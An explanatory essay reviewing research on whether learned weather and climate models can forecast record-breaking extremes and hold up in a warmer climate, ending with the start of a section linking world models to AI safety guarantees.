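Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran the first global test on real weather. For each grid point s and calendar month m, they took the highest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training years of nearly all the models they tested:

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all times t in month m of 1979–2017

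Any later value above r counts as a record, so a mild January day in Siberia can set a heat record. For cold, r is the lowest value, and any later value below it counts. Over land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate weather events, since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors, except that Pangu-Weather did not beat HRES on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The same pattern appeared in 2018, in different seasons and climate zones, and with records defined by a moving 31-day window instead of the calendar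 month.

The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Most of this error came from forecasts that were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The learned models also forecast too few records and tended to miss the same ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in their training data.

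### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues chose their cases based on what happened, which creates a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only on record-breaking days, someone who predicts a record every day will look excellent, because nobody counts the false alarms.

The same selection makes a correct forecast of the average look biased. Suppose the temperature will be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 39. On days hotter than 39, the temperature averages 41, so the forecast is 2 degrees too low on average. On days hotter than 41, the same forecast is 3 degrees too low.

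In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that if a forecast equals the true average of the possible outcomes, raising the threshold never reduces the average shortfall. With bell-shaped uncertainty, the shortfall grows almost linearly. For a standard deviation of one degree, it averages about 1.5 degrees on days more than one degree above the forecast, 2.4 on days more than two above, and 3.3 on days more than three above. Errors that grow almost linearly with the margin are therefore weak evidence of an upper limit.

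Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and checked for it. They reported errors on all days, which showed that no model did well on records by exaggerating everywhere. They also measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. To allow for models whose forecasts were simply too mild, they shifted each forecast:

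shifted forecast = forecast + gain × usual variation of the forecasts

They varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 and compared precision at equal recall. HRES was more precise for all three kinds of record. Finally, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, using only those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors.

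Selection also cannot explain why HRES did better, because selection affects HRES too. If HRES picked one of the four temperatures in the example at random, its forecasts would still average 39 on the days that turned out hottest, and its squared error would be larger than if it had always forecast 39. Either HRES was better at forecasting records, or something else in the comparison helped it.

### Which data count as the truth

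One possible explanation is the data used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues scored learned models against ERA5 and scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. This is the usual practice because each dataset has its own systematic errors, and it avoids penalising a model for differing from a dataset it was not built to match.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, with records from 1979–2019. They scored all the models against the same dataset, then switched datasets. The table gives the errors two days ahead for a fixed set of records, those that ERA5 identified.

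| RMSE on 2020 records, two days ahead | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, scored against ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, scored against the operational analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, scored against ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, scored against the operational analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

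The choice of dataset reverses the ranking for both heat and cold. For wind, HRES is better with either dataset, so the evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion is much stronger for wind than for temperature. The wind result still depends on how the cases are selected. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used only cases in which HRES and a learned model both forecast a wind record, the learned models had smaller errors against ERA5 and mixed results against the operational analysis.

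Zhang and colleagues partly address this for temperature. They also scored the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis, the same dataset used to score HRES, and HRES was still more accurate. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on analyses from 2016 to 2021, so its training included the test year. This makes HRES's lead more impressive, but it weakens Zhang and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the training data lacked such weather. GraphCast still underestimated records from a year it had trained on, so the cause may instead have been squared-error training, which favors smooth forecasts.

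### Ensembles and the records of 2022

Even a correct forecast of the average will predict too few records. In the example, the temperature reaches 42 on one day in four, but the forecast of the average is always 39. An ensemble can put a quarter of its members at 42. Zhang and colleagues tested only single-forecast models. They expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble because those also train on ERA5, but in October 2026 two groups reported tests that mostly contradict that expectation.

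Both groups used a score that avoids the forecaster's dilemma. It replaces every value below the old record r with r itself and then calculates the CRPS as usual:

v(x) = max(x, r)

score = E|v(X) − v(Y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|

Suppose the record is 40, and half the members of a large ensemble forecast 39 while the other half forecast 43. If the temperature reaches 43, the score is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If it reaches 38, the score is also 0.75, because the members at 43 were false alarms. An ensemble with every member below 40 would score 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. Researchers can average this score over every day of the year, including days without a record.

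Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on 2022, using records from 1979–2021. The ensembles were FGN, a small version of GenCast, and the research models ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. Scored against ERA5, all four beat IFS-ENS two days ahead, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the models were 16–19% better than IFS-ENS, but the small GenCast was 29% worse.

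For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew as the researchers raised the threshold further above the old record, but much of it came from days without a record. Two days ahead, about 99% of FGN's improvement came from giving less probability to records that did not happen, and its score on the records that did happen barely changed. Only 28 cases remained at thresholds far above the old record, and on those FGN's forecasts were 18% worse than IFS-ENS's by the ordinary CRPS. Fewer false alarms help anyone who issues heat warnings, but they don't show that a network can extrapolate. The results for cold are better evidence that it can. At the equivalent threshold, FGN's average score on the 203 cold cases that occurred was about half that of IFS-ENS (lower is better).

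Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested the full-sized GenCast and FGN on heat in 2022, up to five days ahead. The temperature was above every member of IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, in 39–45% of record cases, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction, fitted to ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the IFS-ENS figure to 9–16%, which suggests that many of its misses came from systematic errors and too little spread. The learned models still gave better probabilities of a record than the corrected ensemble.

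These figures use the operational analysis as the truth. With ERA5 instead, the learned models' advantage shrank and in some cases disappeared. The two datasets often differ on whether a record occurred. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Wessel and colleagues therefore also used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. For record temperatures at these stations, forecast three to three and a half days ahead, FGN's probabilities were 10–19% better than those of the physics-based IFS-ENS, and GenCast's were 7–16% better. No member of IFS-ENS forecast a record in 62–63% of these cases, compared with 50–52% for the learned ensembles. This is the best evidence in favour of learned models on heat, because neither network trained directly on the stations. But it covers only one year, and the records are relative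 to 1979–2017. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of FGN used for the 2022 forecasts trained on data up to 2021, so its training data may have included local temperatures as high as some of these records.

### Stronger events and familiar events in new places

A local temperature record can still fall within the range of a model's training data. A temperature of 41°C would be a record in many northern cities, but a global model's training data includes thousands of desert temperatures that high. To test whether a model can forecast events stronger than any it was trained on, researchers have to remove the strongest events from its training data.

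In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones and then tested it on Category 5 storms. A gray swan is an event that is possible but absent from the record. Messori and colleagues report that this version forecast the storms poorly, and Zhang and colleagues add that performance improved substantially when the training data included such storms. Because Sun and colleagues deliberately changed the training data, their test is much more direct evidence of a failure to extrapolate than any count of local records. The evidence covers one single-forecast network and one kind of event.

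In a later study, Sun and colleagues examined the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which was about twice the highest amount for that region in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS both forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this success to similar weather in other regions during the training years, and they call the effect "translocation".

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a desert city's wettest day on record brought 70 mm of rain, while tropical coasts often get 150 mm when very humid air rises quickly. A network that has learned this rule from the coasts can forecast 150 mm in the desert when the same conditions arrive there, even though that amount is new for the city. If no place in the training data had ever received more than 70 mm, the network would have to extrapolate the rule to heavier rain. The network was in roughly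 that position when the researchers withheld the strong cyclones from its training data.

Events can also be unusual for reasons that have little to do with strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall in 2020–2024, but worse when storms turned suddenly, as Typhoon Khanun did in 2023. Such storms are rare in the data.

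In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and the temperature fell by more than 34 degrees in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that learned models predicted the front's timing and position three to four days ahead better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not reproduce the temperature contrast across the front. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which would help them predict this front's typical movement but not its extreme temperature contrast.

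### Where cyclones go and how strong they are

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the insurer AXA, evaluated forecasts of position and strength separately in a larger test. They selected 178 tropical cyclones whose winds reached at least 64 knots, the hurricane threshold. For 125 storms from 2021–2023, they compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3, trained only on ERA5, with IFS-ENS. For 53 storms from 2025, they used FGN and an operational version of GenCast, both fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses. Each model made an ensemble of about 50 forecasts per storm, each covering 15 days.

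To score position, they turned the members' predicted storm centres into a smooth map of probability p and looked up its value at the true position y:

score = −log p(y), averaged over lead times

A lower score means that the ensemble gave more probability to the place where the storm went. In 2025, FGN scored better than IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms available for comparison, and GenCast did on 78%. FGN's average score was 12.13, against 13.06 for IFS-ENS, so FGN typically gave the true position about 2.5 times as much probability (e^0.93) as IFS-ENS did. The gap was smaller in 2021–2023, when GenCast beat IFS-ENS on 68% of 106 storms and FourCastNet 3 did on 58%.

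FGN and GenCast also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure better than IFS-ENS, but both underestimated peak winds in the earlier part of the forecasts. IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the operational analysis on average. The learned models' storms were about as weak as ERA5's, even though the developers had fine-tuned both networks on analyses with stronger storms.

Stronger peak winds still tended to accompany lower pressure in the forecasts. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. This is encouraging for FGN, whose training scores each place and variable separately. But a rank correlation does not show whether a storm of a given pressure has the right wind speed, so it would not reveal winds that are too weak in every storm.

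Chalumeau and colleagues tested only storms that formed, so models were not penalised for predicting storms that never did. The position score also ignored ensemble members in which their tracking program did not find the right storm. This excluded 34% of IFS-ENS members in 2025 and 21% of FGN members, so it probably did not favour FGN. Learned models have done less well in other tests. The researchers cite TCBench, a benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone paths better than the learned ensembles.

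### How the results fit together

The winds that steer a cyclone extend over thousands of kilometres and can be ordinary even when the cyclone is exceptional. A network can therefore forecast a record storm's path from patterns like those in its training data, unless the steering winds are also unusual, as they were for Khanun. A cyclone's strongest winds cover a much smaller area, so ERA5's coarse grid represents them least accurately.

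The strength forecasts of DeepMind's hurricane model suggest that better training data can help. But the cyclone records it trained on almost certainly included other Category 5 storms, so the model's usefulness during Hurricane Melissa does not answer the question Sun and colleagues asked.

Two differences explain much of the disagreement about heat between Zhang and colleagues and the later studies. Zhang and colleagues tested networks that forecast an average, which seldom reaches a record, whereas the later studies tested ensembles. The second difference is the choice of reference data, which reversed some rankings. The later studies refute the general claim that learned models cannot forecast local heat records, but not the claim that networks fail on events stronger than anything in their global training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues both say their results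 do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

A city that issues heat warnings could reasonably use a learned ensemble now, preferably alongside a physics-based one, because its worst days will often resemble weather that has occurred somewhere else. The evidence for wind is much less reassuring. A sea wall may have to withstand a storm with no precedent anywhere, and the learned model did poorly in the most direct experiment on such storms.

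### Training on simulated extremes

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, since climate models can produce many plausible events that no one has observed. In one technique, ensemble boosting, modellers find an extreme event in a climate simulation and restart the simulation many times from shortly before it, with tiny changes each time. Some of the new runs produce an even more extreme event. A network trained on these runs would no longer have to extrapolate to events of that strength.

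FourCastNet improved when its training data included strong cyclones, which is a reason to expect training on simulated extremes to work. However, those cyclones came from reanalysis, not simulation. Messori and colleagues consider training on simulations of warmer climates promising but largely untested.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from real storms. They choose a target outcome and measure how far a weather model's forecast is from it. They then use the model's sensitivities to adjust the starting state slightly so that the forecast moves closer to the target, and repeat. They used Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, to produce a storm that turned west towards the US coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms for four other hurricanes. Anyone using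 this method with a learned model would still need to check the results in a physics-based one.

A network may also be able to generate some of the missing events. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and then had the model generate 32 versions of each. Many of the generated storms were as long and intense as the withheld ones. However, the model received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. The test therefore shows that the model can produce rain beyond its training range, but not that it can predict when such rain will fall or how often such storms should occur.

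Simulated extremes also contain the errors of the model that produced them. If a climate model makes heatwaves too short, a network trained on its output will probably make them too short as well. The network's forecasts of unprecedented weather would then be only as trustworthy as the climate model's. This is a reason to keep physics-based models even if networks make most daily forecasts.

Some forecasters combine learned and physics-based models. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers ran a regional physics-based model that used Pangu-Weather's forecasts for the weather at the region's edges. Messori and colleagues report that this extended how far ahead rainfall above 400 mm could be usefully forecast, from 3 days to 8.5. Pangu-Weather supplied the large-scale pattern, which it forecasts well, and the regional model calculated the rain from physical equations. One flood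 cannot show how often this works, but Messori and colleagues found that hybrid methods improved on physics-based forecasts alone across many kinds of extreme weather.

### Experiments that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would repeat the cyclone test with a modern ensemble such as GenCast or FGN. Researchers would train one version on all the data, one without the strongest storms from a single ocean, and one without the strongest storms from every ocean. If only the last version failed, the network would be transferring patterns between regions rather than extrapolating. If all three versions forecast Category 5 storms with realistic probabilities, the case for a built-in limit would be very weak. The same design would work for heat and rain.

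Researchers could avoid the dispute over reference data by testing a network in a simulated climate. They would train it on a long run of a physics-based climate model with the most extreme events withheld, then compare its forecasts with what the climate model produced. They would know the true outcomes exactly, and a run of thousands of years would contain far more than 28 cases of extraordinary heat. Wessel and colleagues also propose using large sets of climate simulations to test learned models on unobserved events. Success would show that a network can extrapolate within the simulated climate, though not necessarily in the real one.

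For real forecasts, Messori and colleagues recommend reporting results for records separately from those for ordinary extremes, starting all models from the same data, and scoring them against independent observations, such as those from weather stations. The tests also need to cover more years and more kinds of weather. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can forecast unprecedented cyclones and rainfall, which are too rare and localised for a single year to provide many cases.

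## Whether learned models hold up in a different climate

A record storm lasts a few days and much of the weather around it is familiar, but a warmer climate shifts the whole range of weather. If daily temperatures in a tropical city vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the climate warms by 3 degrees, half of all days will be hotter than a temperature the city used to exceed about once in 740 days. Where the standard deviation is 5 degrees, the same warming is much less unusual, because more than a quarter of the old days were already hotter than the new average. A global network can learn from examples in hotter places, as GraphCast seems to have done for the Dubai rain, but no place today has the climate that the hottest regions will have once they warm further.

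Nobody can score a simulation of 2080 for decades, either, so researchers have had to find substitutes for the missing outcomes.

### Forecasts from 1955 and 2049

An early indirect test was to start ordinary ten-day forecasts from conditions in a colder or warmer climate. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, did this with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, all trained on data from 1979 onwards. They ran a forecast from every day of 2023 and every day of 1955, which was about 1.4 degrees colder. For the warmer climate, they used a physics-based simulation of 2049, which was about 1.5 degrees warmer than 2023.

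The models forecast near-ground temperature about as accurately in 2049 as in 2023, and somewhat less accurately in 1955. Rackow and colleagues infer that the processes that shape weather over a few days may not change fundamentally as the climate warms. However, the global average temperature drifted during the forecasts:

| Drift over ten days, °C | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 | about 0 | −0.4 |
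| GraphCast | +0.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

AIFS warmed the colder climate and cooled the warmer one, moving both towards the climate of its training data. Pangu-Weather cools by 0.3 degrees whatever the year, and its cooling beyond that in 2049 was the same as that of AIFS. GraphCast's average temperature stayed steady in 2049 because its errors cancelled out, with the land too cool and the tropical oceans too warm.

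A drift of 0.4 degrees does little harm to a ten-day forecast, but AIFS lost more than a quarter of the temperature difference between 2023 and 2049 in those ten days. A drift like that would ruin a simulation meant to measure the difference. The starting state also supplied the warmth, so the experiment shows that learned models can simulate a warm atmosphere for a while, but not that they can predict how warm it should be. It may also make AIFS and GraphCast look better than they are, because their developers had fine-tuned both on data from ECMWF's physics-based model, and a version of the same model produced the simulation of 2049.

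All three models cooled the air strongly over the Weddell Sea, near Antarctica, where the simulated ocean had lost much of its sea ice by 2049. Sea ice is not an input to the models, so their temperatures drifted back towards those typical of the area when it had more ice.

### Moving the map

A network that has learned what usually happens at each place can forecast well in today's climate and still fail when conditions there change. Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) tested for this weakness in *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*. They flipped all the input data and surface conditions north to south, flipped them east to west, and rotated them by 180 degrees of longitude. Air obeys the same laws everywhere, so a model that had learned those laws should make the same forecast, flipped or rotated to match the inputs, apart from rounding errors.

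Fully learned models and hybrids, which combine physical equations with neural networks, failed and produced unphysical results. Höver and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned local relationships that depend on geography, and not the underlying physics. Their conference abstract does not include the models' names or the size of the errors.

The three changes are not equally fair tests. A world reversed from east to west must also spin the other way, and networks like GraphCast have no input for the direction of spin. Turning the map by 180 degrees changes no physical law, so failing that test is better evidence of a weakness in the network. Even so, the real continents will stay where they are, and recognising the Sahara may help a network forecast the weather there. The weakness matters most where the surface changes, as when sea ice melts or people clear a forest.

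### Eight models under one protocol

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the widest comparison, the AI Model Intercomparison Project. It copies a long-standing test of physics-based climate models. Each model receives the observed monthly sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, and simulates the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024. Developers could train only on ERA5 for 1979–2014, which left ten warmer years for testing, although one model, DLESyM, had also trained on the first year and a half of the test period. Six groups submitted eight models, and each model made five simulations.

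The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when each El Niño happened.

Most of the learned models matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than CM4 did, the American physics-based model used for comparison. This is a modest achievement because they were trained on ERA5 and CM4 was not. The learned models also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño well. Their results varied more for the warming of recent decades, which several underestimated.

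The organisers then asked for the same simulations with the sea 2 or 4 degrees warmer everywhere. Physics-based models agree that the land should warm more than the sea in this case, partly because land has less water to cool it through evaporation.

| Model | Design | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land, with a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | physical solver and networks | close to ERA5 | warms more than the sea |
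| DLESyM | network, 6-hour steps | close to ERA5 | warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | networks, daily steps | close to ERA5 | warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | network, 6-hour steps | too weak | cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | network that generates separate snapshots | too weak | cools |
| MD-1.5 | network, monthly steps | too weak | cools |

Half the designs simulated land that cooled when the oceans warmed, which is implausible. In this small group, the models that kept up with the warming of 2015–2024 were also the ones that did not cool the land, so comparing models with real data may help rule out some bad ones. This check is far from reliable, though, because cBottle reproduced the map of warming over 1979–2014 about as well as the better models did and still cooled the land.

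DLESyM's success over land is also less impressive than it looks, because part of the warming there may have come from the input. The network needs a sea temperature at every grid point, so its developers fill in values over land from the nearest oceans, and in these experiments they warmed those values too. The network receives a map of land and sea, which should help it ignore the filled-in values but doesn't guarantee that it will.

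ACE2.1, which does not receive carbon dioxide as an input, followed the historical warming less closely than a similar earlier version that did. Henn and colleagues think the missing input probably explains the difference. The earlier version may therefore have learned to link warming more to the rise in carbon dioxide than to sea surface temperatures.

### Agreement between learned models

Climate scientists often treat the disagreement between models as a rough guide to how uncertain a projection is. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) checked whether learned models can be used this way in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*. They compared five of the AIMIP models with five physics-based ones, after subtracting each model's long-term average at every location.

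For monthly land temperature over 1979–2014, the variance between the learned models was 0.73 squared degrees, compared with 2.18 between the physics-based models. When the sea was 2 degrees warmer, the variance between the learned models rose to 1.42, though this estimate is uncertain (range 0.78 to 1.70). The learned models probably agreed about the past because they had all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5. That shared training data did less to make them agree once sea temperatures were outside the range of the record. Judging the models' reliability by their close agreement about the past would therefore have led to overconfidence.

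The learned models' extremes were also milder. The threshold for the hottest 1% of months was more than a degree higher in the physics-based models, mainly because their seasonal swings were larger. The physics-based models have faults too, including larger average errors and a spread that was too wide compared with ERA5.

### Right statistics, wrong response

A model can reproduce every average and every range in the historical climate and still respond wrongly to a push from outside, such as extra greenhouse gas. A system with one variable is enough to see why. Let x be a temperature's departure from normal, pulled back towards zero at a rate a and disturbed by random noise of strength s:

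dx/dt = −a x + f + noise

With no outside push (f = 0), x varies around zero with variance s²/(2a). A constant push f shifts the average by f/a. If a = 1 and s² = 2, the variance is 1 and a push of 1 raises the average by 1 degree. If a = 2 and s² = 4, the variance is still 1, but the same push raises the average by only half a degree. A scientist who compared the two systems' averages and variability without a push would find no difference.

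Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, proposes testing the response directly. The test nudges one variable j slightly at time 0 and records how the average of each variable k changes afterwards:

R_kj(t) = (change in the average of x_k at time t) / (nudge to x_j at time 0)

Together these responses predict the effect of any small push f that varies over time:

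change in the average of x_k at time t = Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ R_kj(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ

For the one-variable system, R(t) = e^(−at). Under a constant push, the integral approaches f/a, which is the correct long-run response. Researchers can't test a climate model against every possible future, but they can measure R with a limited set of small pushes. However, the formula holds only for small pushes, and 4 degrees of warming may be too large.

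Falasca trained neural networks on a very long run of a small system of equations that imitates the structure of a climate model. When the networks received every variable, they reproduced the system's ordinary behaviour and its responses. When some variables were missing, how well they did depended on which ones remained and how the model represented the effect of the others. Hassanzadeh and colleagues similarly found that networks got error growth wrong in Lorenz's 1996 system when the fast variables were missing. Falasca adds that a model can get the change in the average right and the change in variability wrong, so a test should cover both.

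Learned climate models have failed tests of this kind. Van Loon and colleagues warmed small patches of ocean one at a time in ACE2, which was trained on ERA5, and found that the model did not correctly predict how sea temperature affects the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat. Wu and colleagues later showed that developers can solve this particular problem, but Falasca expects general-purpose learned models to keep failing in other cases, especially once they include an ocean that responds.

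### Separating carbon dioxide from warmth

Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2's developers repeatedly had trouble getting the model to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature, because the two rose together in the historical record.

One version of ACE2 was trained to imitate a physics-based atmosphere model, SHiELD, over the historical period. When researchers gave it the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, it warmed unrealistically little. Another version was trained on simulations in which the climate had already settled at present-day, doubled or quadrupled carbon dioxide. It did well at tripled carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data, and it matched SHiELD's heaviest rain more closely than a coarser version of SHiELD did. But when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, its atmosphere reached the final warm climate in only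 about 90 days. The ocean should have delayed this warming for much longer, and the jump violated conservation of energy.

The developers then added training simulations in which carbon dioxide changed at random while the sea warmed. The new version separated the effects of carbon dioxide and sea warming much better, even in combinations left out of training, and it needed about a quarter fewer training samples than either earlier version. The earlier failures therefore came largely from the design of the training data.

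The remedy depends on a physics-based model to generate the data, so the network inherits that model's errors, as it would with simulated extremes. Beucler and colleagues point out that doing well on held-out simulations shows that the network matches the physics-based model, but not that it matches the Earth.

### NeuralGCM and the hybrid approach

NeuralGCM, from Google, is the best-known hybrid model. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, describe how its state X changes:

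∂X/∂t = Φ(X) + Ψ(X)

Φ solves the equations of large-scale motion, heat and moisture, much like the solver in any physics-based model. Ψ is a neural network that takes in one vertical column of air at a time and adds the effects of clouds, rain, radiation and small-scale motion. It also corrects some of Φ's numerical errors.

The developers train the solver and the neural network together. They wrote the solver so that a computer can calculate how each output depends on each input. They can then trace the error in a forecast of several days back through the solver to the network's weights, and adjust those weights to improve the whole model. Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine instead trained their cloud network separately and then put it into a climate model.

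NeuralGCM's physical equations seem to help with modest warming. Kochkov and colleagues trained one version of the model only on 1979–2000 and tested it on each later year up to 2021. Its forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern were still about as accurate 20 years after its training data ended, although its four-day forecasts of temperature and humidity got somewhat worse. They also compared GraphCast with another version of NeuralGCM, both trained on data up to 2017. By 2022, GraphCast's errors had grown by a few per cent, while those of NeuralGCM and HRES had hardly changed.

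Larger warming caused more problems. The developers ran 34-year simulations with the sea 1, 2 and 4 degrees warmer, each from eight starting dates. Six of the eight runs stayed stable at 1 degree, six at 2 degrees and four at 4 degrees. At 1 and 2 degrees, the stable run they examined showed the main expected changes, such as extra warming near the poles and high in the tropical atmosphere, but tropical winds changed in the opposite direction from those in the physics-based model CESM. The developers judged the 4-degree results unrealistic. The warmed simulations also drifted. With the sea 1 degree warmer, the simulation ended about 0.25 degrees from where it should have been, an error a quarter the size of the warming being studied.

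The newer version in AIMIP matched CM4's near-ground temperatures fairly well even at 4 degrees. But Henn and colleagues compared only conditions near the ground, and the earlier failure appeared in winds and temperatures throughout the atmosphere, so the newer version may still have that fault.

Kochkov and colleagues give NeuralGCM's column-by-column network the latitude of each column and a set of learned numbers specific to each grid point. *Machine learning in atmospheric models with generalization in space and time*, a research group's project page, instead suggests that the network has no information about its location, and so could apply what it learns from a Spanish winter to a British summer. The latitude and grid-point inputs could let the network memorise local patterns, and they may help explain why the hybrid models tested by Höver and colleagues failed when the map was moved.

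### Whether a hybrid satisfies the defenders of physical laws

NeuralGCM gives defenders of physical models much of what they want, because it calculates the large-scale motion of the atmosphere with equations that physicists have tested elsewhere. Its neural network is harder to accept because it merges clouds, radiation and everything else into one correction, and the developers say they cannot separate the effects of the individual processes. Some of the network's behaviour looks sensible, such as warming the air near the ground by day and cooling it at night, but Kawamleh's objection to learned cloud formulas still applies. This version also doesn't take carbon dioxide as an input, so nobody can use it to predict what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled over an unchanged sea.

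Some physical knowledge can be built into a network's inputs. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) trained networks to predict the effects of small-scale moist processes, using a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet, then tested them on the same planet with a sea 4 degrees warmer. A plain network that received temperature and moisture explained 72% of the variation (R² = 0.72) in the original climate and 26% (R² = 0.26) in the warmer one.

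Another network received relative humidity and a measure of how strongly air would rise. Warmer air can hold far more water, so the amount of moisture soon exceeds the range of the training data, while relative humidity mostly stays between 0 and 100%. This network's score fell from 0.72 to 0.46 in the warmer climate. The researchers' own method, which was also trained on temperatures and moisture from the warmer climate but not the correct outputs, fell from 0.75 to 0.53. Choosing inputs that change little with warming evidently helps, but every network still lost much of its skill. The scores also measure single predictions, not long simulations in which errors build up.

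CliMA, a climate model from a group of American researchers, relies more on physical laws. It calculates radiation explicitly and enforces the conservation of mass and energy, while networks handle narrower tasks, such as the mixing of air between a cloud and its surroundings. For snow, its developers argue that today's range of latitudes and altitudes probably already covers the conditions of a warmer world, so a network may not have to extrapolate. This is a strong reason to trust the snow component, and it could guide decisions about where to use networks. However, Beucler and colleagues illustrate the model's skill with forecasts for the third week ahead, which do not test it in a warmer climate.

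### Evidence available before the climate changes

Only the observed record can test these models against real outcomes. Developers could train every kind of learned model on 1979–2000 and score its simulation of the years since, as Kochkov and colleagues did for forecasts. They could also freeze today's models and score them each year as the world warms. Such tests can rule out a model that misses warming that has already happened. But the training and test periods differ by well under a degree, so passing is weak evidence of how a model would perform at 2 degrees of warming or more.

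Physics-based climate models allow a harder test. Researchers could take several that disagree about future warming and treat each as if it were the real Earth. They would train the same kind of network on each one's past alone, then use it to simulate a warmer climate. If each network reproduced its climate model's future, the past would contain enough information to learn how the climate responds, at least in those simulated worlds. If the networks all gave much the same answer, they would not be learning the response from the data. Failure would be a strong reason not to use the method on the real Earth, but success would be weaker evidence, because the Earth may differ from every climate model.

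Developers would also have to stop choosing networks by the accuracy of their short forecasts. In the ACE project, the version with the lowest forecast error did not always have the most accurate climate. Its developers check for this during training by running eight five-year simulations after each pass through the data. AIMIP could add small perturbations like Falasca's and runs that vary carbon dioxide separately from sea surface temperature.

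For some uses, a learned model does not need to simulate climates outside the known range. Once a physics-based model such as SHiELD has simulated doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, the learned model ACE2 can simulate the climates in between. ACE2 uses roughly 700 times less energy per simulated year than SHiELD, so planners could run many more simulations of rare floods or heatwaves. They would still rely on SHiELD to estimate how much the climate changes.

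## Why weather is easier to check than an open environment

Planners who use a climate model can weigh its results against other evidence before they act. Some AI safety researchers want to rely on a model more heavily, allowing an AI system to act only after a calculation with a model of the world shows that the action is safe. Such a model would have to cover people and software as well as physical processes, and an error in it could allow a harmful action.

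### Safety guarantees that depend on a world model

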